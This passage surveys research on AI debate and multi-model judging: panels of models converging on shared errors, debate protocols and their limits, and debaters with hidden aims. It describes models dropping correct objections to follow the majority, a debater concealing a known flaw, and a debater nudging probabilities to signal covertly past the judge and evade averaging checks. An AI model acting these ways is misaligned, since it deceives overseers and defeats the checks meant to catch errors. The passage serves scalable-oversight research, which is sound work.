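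In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 programs were correct. The models first judged each program independently. In each of three further rounds, each model saw the other six models' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and judged the program again. Shu dropped any program for which a model gave a response without a readable verdict, which left 291 programs.

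The panel was unanimous on 39.5% of these programs at first, on 95.2% after one round of discussion and on 99.3% after three. Its accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The discussion corrected two wrong majority verdicts and didn't change any correct ones to wrong.

But the remaining errors became harder to spot. Before the discussion, the panel was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, all unanimously. In one case, a model that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection, saying that most reviewers thought the program was correct.

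This also left less for an outside check to correct. Shu replaced each model's vote in turn with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Before the discussion, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, always for the better. It changed no decisions after any of the three discussion rounds. The benefit was small even before the discussion, since the eight changes involved only two programs.

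To find out what caused the agreement, Shu repeated the first discussion round with different information. The table covers the 280 programs with usable results in every condition.

| What the models saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43.2% |
| Only a request to take a second look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
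| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the increase in unanimity that came with full discussion did not require seeing the other models' verdicts. A request to look again, with no information about the other models, produced 79.6% of the increase, and showing the verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5%. Seeing the real verdicts raised unanimity by another six percentage points, and seeing the reasons raised it by about four more.

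The votes had more influence on *which way* the models changed their minds. In the full discussion, 96.3% of first-round changes moved towards the majority the model had seen, and 89.5% still did when the verdicts were random. Shu recommends running any outside check before the models see one another's verdicts or take a second look.

Of the programs that Shu dropped in the first discussion round, 31.1% had originally split the panel four to three, compared with 3.7% of those that remained, so the results describe mostly easier cases. One model caused most of the losses, but the pattern was the same without it. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8% to 97.2% after one round.

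An interim vote need not suppress dissent if the procedure keeps minority answers visible. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told each panel member which answer had won the previous round's vote. Each panel was made up of four copies of the same small model, and the researchers tested four models on six benchmarks. When every copy saw all the others' answers, announcing the vote raised average accuracy for the two smallest models, by 1.2 and 3.1 percentage points, and lowered it slightly for the two larger ones. When each copy saw only some of the others' answers, announcing the vote raised average accuracy for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

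Nguyen and colleagues got better results by adding a filter. Another model reads the answers and the vote result, then selects the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The panel sees these answers unchanged in the next round, along with the vote and a measure of how confident each copy was. In one example, two of three copies answered 117 to an arithmetic problem, and the third correctly answered 124. The panel kept the wrong answer after ordinary discussion but reached the right one with the filter.

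This method had the highest average accuracy for all four models, whether the copies could see all the others' answers or only some. The vote itself seems to have helped a little. Removing it but keeping the filter lowered accuracy on arithmetic by about five points for the two smallest models, though accuracy on formal logic hardly changed. Results varied a good deal between runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

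## How many rounds does it take to expose a flaw inside a long AI argument?

A critic who wants to expose a flaw can still fail, because the judge can read only a small part of a long argument or because the critic can't find the flaw. If the critic knows where the flaw is, a debate can reach it in few rounds. If neither debater knows, extra rounds alone don't help. Newer protocols therefore limit the arguments a debater may use, or ask the critic for something easier than finding the flaw.

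### Descending to the false claim

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their debate rules with a claim about prime numbers. Alice says that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are only 8. Suppose the judge has time to test only five numbers. Alice has to support her total by splitting it into parts:

- 9 primes up to 20 (false)
  - 5 primes up to 10 (false)
    - 3 primes up to 5 (true)
    - 2 primes from 6 to 10 (false)
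  - 4 primes from 11 to 20 (true)

Bob disputes Alice's count of 5, and then her count of 2. The judge tests the numbers from 6 to 10, finds only one prime, 7, and rejects Alice's original claim. Bob always has something to dispute, because a wrong total must have at least one wrong part.

Doubling the range adds only one round. If Alice made a claim about the first million numbers, Bob could get down to a single number in 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

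Irving and colleagues used the same kind of descent to work out what debate can achieve in principle. Their debaters have unlimited computing power, but their judge runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Each extra statement lets the judge settle a harder class of question.

| Statements | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Does 83 × 97 equal 8,051? The judge multiplies. |
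| One | NP | Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90? Alice names 83, and the judge divides. |
| Two | The next level up, Σ₂P | Is there a rota that works whichever combination of staff is ill? Alice gives a rota, Bob names a combination, and the judge checks it. |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in a board game of limited length? The debaters play it out. |

Complexity theorists believe that each class contains questions that the one above it does not, though nobody has proved this.

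PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical number of steps. Suppose a computation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob disputes either the first half or the second. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The memory has to be small because the judge must read what Alice says it contains. Bob must also know which half is wrong each time.

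### When debaters can only list facts

The descent is efficient because a claim such as "5 primes up to 10" commits Alice to facts that the judge never has to look at. Kovařík and Carey studied what happens when debaters can't make such claims. In a *feature debate*, each debater discloses up to N individual facts, and the judge updates on them by Bayes' rule without considering why the debaters chose them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

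If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the debate leads to the true answer, because either debater could disclose all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the error can be as large as possible.

For example, one side may need more facts than the other. Suppose a program is correct only if it passes three tests, and it passes all three, but N is 2. Its defender can show two passes, and the critic only has to avoid mentioning the third test. The judge's estimate that the program is correct then stops at whatever chance the judge gives it of passing the third test, whether that is 50% or 10%.

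Sometimes the judge can't draw any conclusion until the debaters have disclosed every fact. Suppose several switches control one light, and each switch reverses it. If one switch is equally likely to be on or off and the judge doesn't know its position, the chance that the light is on stays at 50%, however many of the other switches the debaters disclose. If the judge instead expects most switches to be off, each "on" switch a debater discloses reverses the judge's confident opinion, which gives the last speaker a large advantage.

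A dishonest debater can also stall. For example, a dishonest critic might show that the program can't read dates written with slashes. This looks fatal until the honest defender spends a turn showing that the firm's files contain no such dates. If the critic raises enough complications like this, the defender runs out of turns.

Feature debates work better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a program is good, and three facts would each double the odds while one would halve them. If each debater can disclose up to two facts, the judge hears two in favour and one against, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. All four facts would give 4 to 1, or 80%, so the judge's estimate is too low, but it doesn't depend on who speaks last. If the debaters disclose their strongest facts first, the judge can stop as soon as the trailing side can no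 longer catch up.

A few disclosures are also enough if most of the facts hardly matter. Kovařík and Carey consider debaters who reveal one binary digit of a fact at a time, from a list in which each fact can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If each debater makes N disclosures, the error is at most L / 2^⌊√N⌋, where L is the most that the answer could vary. With 9 disclosures each, the error is at most an eighth of L, and with 100 it is less than a thousandth of L.

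Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the speaking order. If this changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. A small change doesn't show that the debate works, though. In the example with three tests, the judge ends at 50% no matter who speaks last, although the right answer is 100%.

They also think broader claims are critical to making debate work. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. The debaters continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel.

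### Evasion and cross-examination

The descent works only if Alice states her sub-claims clearly. In the human debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019 and wrote up in 2020, dishonest debaters often avoided being clear. One pretended not to understand an awkward question and replied with a different one. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable.

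Narrowing each round to one disputed claim made it harder to change the subject, but debaters could still exploit ambiguous wording, as in the iceberg dispute. Alice could do the same when counting primes by saying that there are 3 up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, her count for that range is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in it is 7, so her count is wrong. Alice can choose whichever meaning avoids Bob's latest objection.

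*Cross-examination* takes that choice away from her. Bob may question a copy of Alice as she was when she made the statement, so the copy doesn't know what he has objected to since. He can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the copies consistently say that the range excludes 5, he attacks the claim about that range. If they consistently say that it includes 5, he attacks the addition. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction.

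People can't copy themselves, so the researchers devised substitutes. In one, the debaters replay the debate whenever a debater's answer surprises the opponent. Copying is easier with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the same model can answer with the later messages removed from its context.

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Alice in effect commits to every detail of an argument too long to write down, and Bob can ask about any detail he needs. This assumes Bob knows what Alice knows and can predict her copies' answers. Barnes and colleagues found the rule promising in several practical examples, but thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

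### Errors that neither debater can find

Cross-examination makes Alice commit to an argument, but Bob must still know which part to attack, and in an *obfuscated argument* he doesn't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains this with a factoring example credited to Barnes.

Alice claims that a 300-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes chosen at random. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly convince both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

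Alice divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. He picks a range at random, and she divides it into ten again. Bob needs about 150 rounds to get down to a single number, and he must guess correctly in nearly all of them.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she needs no more skill than Bob. The judge can't reject her argument just because Bob insists it contains an error somewhere, since Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

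### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the debaters put the whole argument in writing. In its simplest form:

1. Alice writes out every step of an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step and decides the debate on it.

One exchange is enough because Bob can examine the written steps himself, without working through Alice's summaries. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The guarantee holds for each question.

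Alice can't use this protocol to defend the false claim about the 300-digit number, because she would have to write out around 10¹⁵⁰ failed divisions. But the protocol also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write down.

The rules change when human judgement is uncertain. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study because its method is flawed. She predicts a 3/4 probability that a person would agree with her. If Bob disputes that prediction, the organisers ask a group of people whether they agree with Alice. She wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

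Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The guarantee therefore depends on a number K, which limits how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgements. If no judgement's probability changes by more than 1 percentage point, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than K percentage points. Checking the disputed step takes a number of judgements proportional to K². With the paper's constants, that is millions of judgements even when K is 1, though a practical version would presumably use far fewer. In an argument with T steps, K could be as large as T, but the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T.

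### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out these steps:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the current claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
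4. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. She chooses a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. A human judge settles the last claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer and whether she predicted the direction.

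In the factoring example, Bob can say that the 300-digit number is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the factor, and that each range has a 10% chance of being the one. These estimates are consistent. Unless Alice knows where the factor is, she will probably choose a range without it, where Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, his estimate for each part is 1%. His error shrinks with each further division, so she earns very little.

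Bob could abuse this freedom by casting doubt on a true claim. If the argument is *stable*, the protocol discourages this by raising the stakes as the debate descends. An argument has stability ρ if an error of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

Suppose ρ is 4 and Bob gives a true claim a probability of 50%. To stay consistent, he must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points about one of the sub-claims. Alice chooses that sub-claim, and the stakes are now four times as high, so Bob gains nothing by moving the error there. The human judge eventually exposes the error.

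Honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer. Bob is protected against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is fragile, because he can give low probabilities to many of its sub-claims. As a result, the rules can also reject a correct argument that is fragile.

Each debate needs the judge only once, but honest Alice's expected reward may be as small as 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, so it may take many debates to distinguish honesty from dishonesty during training.

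The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so individual debates can reward the wrong answer. It assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds a good response to it. If stable, answerable arguments are available for nearly all questions, Alice's best strategy answers nearly all of them correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists and that he doesn't need vastly more computation than Alice. But the computation he needs grows at least eightfold with each extra sub-claim per level, so the number of sub-claims must stay small. Their proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so a developer would have to find him by training instead.

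### Ruling out arguments that hang on one claim

Li and colleagues' *fractional block sensitivity* protocol (2026) handles the same class of problems with a guarantee for each question. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. He doesn't have to give probabilities or know which sub-claims are true.

Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 published papers support a statistical method. She lists 66 that support it and 33 that don't. If most of the papers actually don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least about a 26% chance of picking a false one.

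If Alice had listed only 50 supporting papers, a single false entry could have reversed the conclusion, and Bob would have had only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses the debate for that reason.

The general rule works the same way. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity. With 66 supporting papers, each sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so Bob gives each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, the total is 50.

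Each level of the debate then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Her answers must support her conclusion.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

At the bottom, a human judge checks the one remaining claim.

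If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same bound holds at each level, so after d levels he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing her.

With ρ at 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. An honest Alice never loses if she can find an argument below the limit and answer all its sub-claims, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. About 300 runs would expose a false claim with 99% probability. By comparison, three levels of 99 sub-claims each would give 970,299 claims at the bottom.

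Each run can therefore be short, but the number of runs grows quickly with the depth of the argument. Li and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between allowing delicate arguments and limiting the computation needed to check them.

Alice's argument about the 300-digit number fails this test when ρ is 4, because it depends on all ten ranges being free of factors and so has a sensitivity of 10. An honest Alice with a real prime couldn't use that argument either. She could instead report many Miller–Rabin tests, because a number that isn't prime fails most of them.

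| | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Fractional block sensitivity (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the critic supplies | The location of a wrong step | Probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong | A sensitivity check and a random choice of sub-claim |
| Human judgements | A number that doesn't grow with the argument's length, or about K² if judgement is uncertain | One per debate, with many debates in training | One per run, with a number of runs proportional to ρ^d × log n for a question of length n |
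| Guarantee | For each question | On average | For each question |
| Main assumption | Alice can write out the whole argument | An honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer its sub-claims | An honest Alice has an argument of low sensitivity and can answer its sub-claims |

The guarantee for each question also gives the debaters a stronger reason to be honest. Under the 2026 protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy* for each debater, meaning that neither can do better by being dishonest, whatever the other does. Under prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable without that dependence.

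### Could a better protocol need fewer queries?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without a new source of information. They treat human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that a protocol can query it but can't see how it produces its answers. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, finding a flawed sub-claim with reasonable probability takes a number of queries proportional to ρ^d.

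In the proof, a checker can see the whole tree of claims and ask about any m of those at the bottom. Some sets of bottom claims would reverse the conclusion if every claim in the set were false. Li and colleagues show that there is always such a set for which the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of its claims. If the errors are in that set and the checker misses them, it sees exactly what it would have seen if Alice were right.

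To be right with probability 90% in both cases, the checker must make at least 0.8 × ρ^d queries. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that is at least 52 queries. Adding rounds doesn't lower this minimum, because the checker can already choose each question based on the previous answers and talk to Alice without limit.

The lower bound counts Bob's queries together with the judge's, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 protocol, which needs only a fixed number of human judgements. Each of Bob's queries is a prediction of what a person would say. In the 2023 protocol, he can check every written step this way and take only one to the judge. Li and colleagues note that the same approach would work here with a single query by the judge, but the debaters' work would grow with the size of the whole tree, which has 970,299 bottom claims in the example with 99 papers.

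The bound also assumes that the bottom claims are all different. If many of them repeat the same question, one answer settles them all.

Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might go further by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by relaxing the black-box assumption. Computer scientists have powerful methods for checking a computation when they can see its code, but Li and colleagues doubt these would work for human judgement, which has no code to read. They also describe work by Chen, Kalai and Xi in which a single AI system proves its answer without a critic. One result in that work requires the answers to follow a simple algebraic pattern, and human judgements have no obvious reason to follow one.

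### When the evidence shares a hidden fault

The two newer protocols favour arguments with many pieces of evidence, because a few errors can't overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a way to put a fragile argument into this form. Alice supplies several independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement the argument needs, and the majority decides. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of 11 pieces is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

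The pieces must be independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the judge can't establish this just by asking about more pieces. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, works out what could happen if the pieces aren't independent. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and says that no specialist has checked the argument.

Suppose all the pieces rely on the same faulty source, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each piece still has a 10% error rate, so checking pieces one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But they all fail together, so the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, no matter how many pieces there are.

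Weaker connections matter too. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of *r*, the average of *s* pieces is only as reliable, in terms of variance, as that of

*s* / (1 + (*s* − 1)*r*)

independent pieces. With a correlation of 0.01, this never rises above 100.

The post also uses Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, to limit how often the majority can be wrong. For very many pieces with an error rate of *p* below 1/2, the limit is

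*rp*(1 − *p*) / (*rp*(1 − *p*) + (½ − *p*)²)

With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.01, this is about 0.6%. Adding more pieces doesn't reduce it.

A fault that makes every piece fail isn't generally the worst case, although the post treats it as one. At the same error rate and correlation, such a fault would mislead the majority only about 0.1% of the time. A fault that affects just over half the pieces is worse, because it can occur more often without raising the correlation. When the correlation is 1, the formula gives 36%, although the majority can't be wrong more than 10% of the time. The formula is still a valid upper limit, and the main objection stands, because extra evidence can't remove a shared fault.

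According to the post, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem is correct under its assumptions. But without independence, the vote may answer a different question from the one the judge asked. Alice can win by honestly reporting what most of the evidence shows, even though the original claim is false. The 2026 protocol has the same weakness if the rule for combining sub-claims is wrong. Bob can find papers that Alice has misreported, but if most of the 99 papers used the same faulty data and the judge can't detect the fault, every entry on her list may pass.

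Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that independence must be established by other means, but leave open how. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and refusing to rely on a majority vote when the resulting limit is too high. A patient debater could defeat this by building a clean record first. The debaters could also debate whether the evidence is independent, but the judge would then need a reason to trust the evidence in that debate.

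## Do the results on voting carry over to AI debate?

The results on voting carry over to AI debate only in part. Holding a debate before every vote is meant to bring out flaws that both debaters would rather not mention. Most AI debates already discourage this silence, because they offer only two answers and reward each debater when the other loses. But if only the debater defending a flawed option knows about the flaw, no schedule of debates and votes gives that debater a reason to disclose it.

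Nobody seems to have tried open-debate voting with AI debaters. Two searches of a large preprint archive in October 2026 found no work that applies or tests it, but they didn't cover journals or the wider web. The term "open debate" has a different meaning in the AI literature. Elasky and colleagues explain that it refers to a debate in which one debater chooses which side to defend and the other must oppose it.

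The table compares Hafer and Landa's assumptions with a typical AI debate. No source seems to make this comparison, so the last column is inference. The worked examples below are also inference, except those with a cited source.

| Hafer and Landa's model | Typical AI debate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Several options, eliminated one vote at a time | Two answers and one verdict | A single debate is enough, if the other assumptions hold |
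| Debaters care which option wins, and dislike risk | Debaters earn a reward for winning | They can't both strictly prefer silence |
| Debaters don't know how voters will react to an argument | Debaters may have learned to predict the judge | Silence is harder to sustain |
| Either debater can make every argument | One side may know things that the other doesn't | A flaw can stay hidden under any schedule |
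| Voters choose for themselves and think ahead | One judge, often a model standing in for a person | The timing of disclosure depends on how the judge votes |
| Listeners correctly work out what each argument means for them | Judges can misunderstand | Disclosing a flaw may not change the verdict |

### Two answers and one verdict

*Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building AI judges, describes the usual format. Two debaters argue for a set number of rounds, often three to five, and the judge then reads the whole transcript and picks a winner. The human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave an opinion at the start and could question the debaters in each of three rounds, but they still made one final choice between "true" and "false". According to Hafer and Landa's first theorem, a single debate brings out everything that matters when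 there are only two options.

Sometimes there are only two options because the researchers removed the others. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions with four possible answers, but kept only the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor. A firm with four programs can't do this, because it doesn't know which program is best.

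Irving and colleagues instead have the debaters narrow the choice. There are many possible holiday destinations, but each debater names only one, so the judge never has to vote on the rest. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice has to name the best, because otherwise Bob will name a better one and win.

Intermediate votes could still matter when a judge works through a fixed shortlist of answers, plans or programs and each debater has a lasting interest in which one survives. In the closest proposal in the AI literature, Irving and colleagues suggest holding one debate per action for a system that acts step by step, such as a robot. But they treat each debate as a separate zero-sum game. In the lease example, the left debater speaks early to save Fast for a later vote. A debater rewarded only for winning the current debate would not have that reason to speak early, though she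 might still mention the leases if she was losing.

### Why zero-sum debaters can't both want silence

Let *A* and *B* be the two debaters' expected rewards, and suppose that *B* = −*A* whatever happens. If the first debater strictly prefers silence, then

- *A*(silence) > *A*(disclosure), and therefore
- *B*(silence) = −*A*(silence) < −*A*(disclosure) = *B*(disclosure).

The second debater would rather disclose, and will do so if he can make the argument. This is true for any number of options. It fails when the rewards are not zero-sum, as with the leases:

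- silence gives each debater −0.250, for a total of −0.500
- disclosure gives each debater −0.278, for a total of −0.556

Disclosure lowers the total, so both debaters can lose by it.

The designer of an AI debate can therefore change the rewards instead of adding votes. For example, each of the three programs could have its own debater, who earns 1 if that program wins and 0 otherwise. If nobody mentions the leases, Cautious wins and Fast's debater earns 0. If she mentions them, Fast has an even chance of winning, so she mentions them even though there is only one debate.

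A zero-sum reward doesn't guarantee disclosure, though. If the judge is equally likely to choose either debater with or without the argument, both debaters are indifferent about disclosing it. The proof also assumes that they agree about the odds. If each thinks the argument would help the other, neither will disclose it.

Not every AI debate experiment uses a zero-sum reward. Michael and colleagues, whose main experiments used human debaters, scored each one by log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer. At 50%, each debater scores −1. Suppose a passage from the story would move the judge to 80% for one answer or the other, with equal probability. Each debater can then expect

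½ × log₂ 0.8 + ½ × log₂ 0.2 ≈ −1.32

Both debaters would do better to leave the passage out, even though there are only two answers. Hafer and Landa's theorem for two options doesn't apply here, because the debaters are rewarded for the judge's confidence as well as the verdict. Both do better by leaving the passage out only if neither can tell whom it will help. Michael and colleagues' debaters had read the story, so they could often tell which side a passage would help.

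A suitable reward also has to produce the intended behaviour in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a system trained by debate would be honest, and requires that training to have "exploration guarantees". Without enough exploration, two debaters that had learned to keep quiet might never discover that one of them would gain by speaking.

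### Debaters who can predict the judge

AI debaters may know more about how their judge will react than Hafer and Landa's debaters know about their voters. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that people don't have to judge every debate. Debaters trained against such a model would have many chances to learn how it reacts.

The debaters don't need to predict the judge very accurately for the silence about the leases to break down. Let *r* be the probability that the judge will move right on hearing about them. If the right debater mentions them, he can expect

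−*r* × (1/3)² − (1 − *r*) × (2/3)²

When *r* is above 7/12, or about 58%, this is better than the −1/4 he gets from silence. By symmetry, the left debater speaks when *r* is below 5/12. If both debaters have the same forecast and it is right 60% of the time, one of them will always want to speak, so a single debate is enough.

The silence is therefore most likely to last when the judge's reaction is hard to predict. Kovařík and Carey's basic model gives the debaters perfect information about the world. They list imperfect information as an extension and say it is particularly relevant to questions about human preferences. Whether a program handles the year 2100 correctly is a matter of fact, and a capable debater can probably predict how the judge will react to a failed test. It may be harder to predict how much a firm cares about leases that end after 2100, because that is partly a matter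 of preference.

### When only one side knows about the flaw

Suppose the panel has heard about the leases and now favours Thorough. Only Thorough's debater knows that the program corrupts its records when two people use it at once. If the panel found out, it would choose Cautious. The panel votes first between Fast and Thorough, then between the winner and Cautious, with a debate before each vote.

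| What Thorough's debater does | What the panel chooses | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the fault | Thorough | −0.111 |
| Discloses it before the first vote | Cautious | −0.250 |
| Discloses it before the second vote | Cautious | −0.250 |

The debater who knows about the fault never discloses it, and neither more debates nor a different agenda would give him a reason to. A zero-sum reward doesn't help either, because his opponent would gain from disclosure but doesn't know there is anything to disclose. Open-debate voting relies on the losing side to disclose whatever could still change the result, which the opponent can't do here.

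The judge can't infer anything from the debater's silence if a debater for a sound program couldn't prove that it was free of such faults, because he would have nothing to show either. In that case, a judge who starts out thinking that 5% of programs have a fault like this will still think so after both debates.

Experiments often avoid this problem by giving both debaters the same source. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), both debaters could read the whole story and the judge could not. Michael and colleagues did the same, but in 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had still missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

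In practice, the system that wrote a program may have a record of the tests it skipped, while a critic built from the same model may never see it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) includes a formal model of debate with a similar imbalance, in which only the prover has a *witness*, meaning information that helps verify its claim. The paper contrasts this with an earlier model in which the prover announces the witness at the start.

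That rule works for evidence that supports the prover's claim, because the prover benefits from sharing it. It would not make Thorough's debater disclose the fault. To expose it, the organisers would have to give the critic direct access to the development logs or let it run its own tests.

### One judge in place of a panel

A single judge is formally a panel of one, so Hafer and Landa's theorems still apply if she votes as they assume. When the first vote is between Cautious and Fast and the second is between the winner and Thorough, a judge who thinks ahead votes for Fast in the first vote, so the left debater doesn't need to hurry.

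A judge model might choose the program it currently prefers, without thinking ahead. If nobody mentioned the leases, it would eliminate Fast, and the right debater would then mention the leases before the second vote. The left debater can expect −0.347 if she waits for this and −0.278 if she mentions the leases first, so she mentions them at once. In this case, the judge gets the information sooner than a judge that thinks ahead would.

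If the first vote is between Fast and Thorough, Hafer and Landa's proof requires an uninformed judge to commit to one of them. A model that chose at random would not meet this condition. A bias towards always choosing the program listed first would have the same effect as a commitment, because the model's choice would be predictable.

Adding more judges doesn't turn an AI debate into open-debate voting. In one protocol from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, several model judges read a debate transcript, then discuss it among themselves for three rounds to agree on one of two statements. The instructions give the debaters no chance to speak between those rounds.

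### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater often has several true arguments that would win, and can choose which to make, how to frame them and in what order. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what a debater can do with that freedom. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and can do so with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, though nobody asked it about the cause.

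Hafer and Landa's definition of full revelation doesn't prevent this, because it covers only arguments that could change the outcome. The order of arguments has no effect on their voters' final beliefs, which depend only on how many arguments moved them each way, but order and emphasis may influence real judges. Holland and colleagues note that a debate can reach the right verdict and still influence later judgments. If so, a slanted but true argument could affect more decisions when there are more judging stages.

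They model a debater as maximising

*U* = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is its success at the task, such as winning the debate, Ψ is a hidden aim and λ is the weight it puts on that aim.

This formula also shows how a zero-sum reward could fail. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and disclosing an argument would raise one debater's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that both debaters have a hidden aim that is worth 0.2 to each if the judge stays uninformed. The debater whom the argument favours then gets 0.7 from silence and 0.6 from disclosure. The other debater gets 0.7 from silence and 0.4 from disclosure, so both stay silent.

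Holland and colleagues apply the framework to doubly-efficient debate, in the version where human judgement is uncertain. At each step, Alice reports a probability and Bob may challenge it. Bob has to allow for some random error, so Alice can nudge every probability slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the task. When the sensitivity limit K is 1, nudges of less than 1/2,400 (about 0.04 percentage points) leave her chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the value it should have.

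One such nudge reveals almost nothing, but over many uncertain steps the information adds up. The lower bound on the information revealed grows with the number of steps and the square of the nudge's size, up to a limit. Because the bound is only a minimum, it doesn't show that short arguments are safe.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. The run must be at least 256 steps long to catch nudges of 1/2,400, and four times as long to catch nudges half that size, which gives the judge more to check. Alice could probably still evade the test by alternating upward and downward nudges in a prearranged pattern, which would keep the average error near zero. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied. Their results are theoretical, and they don't report tests on real models.

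### Designing rewards for agents with unknown aims

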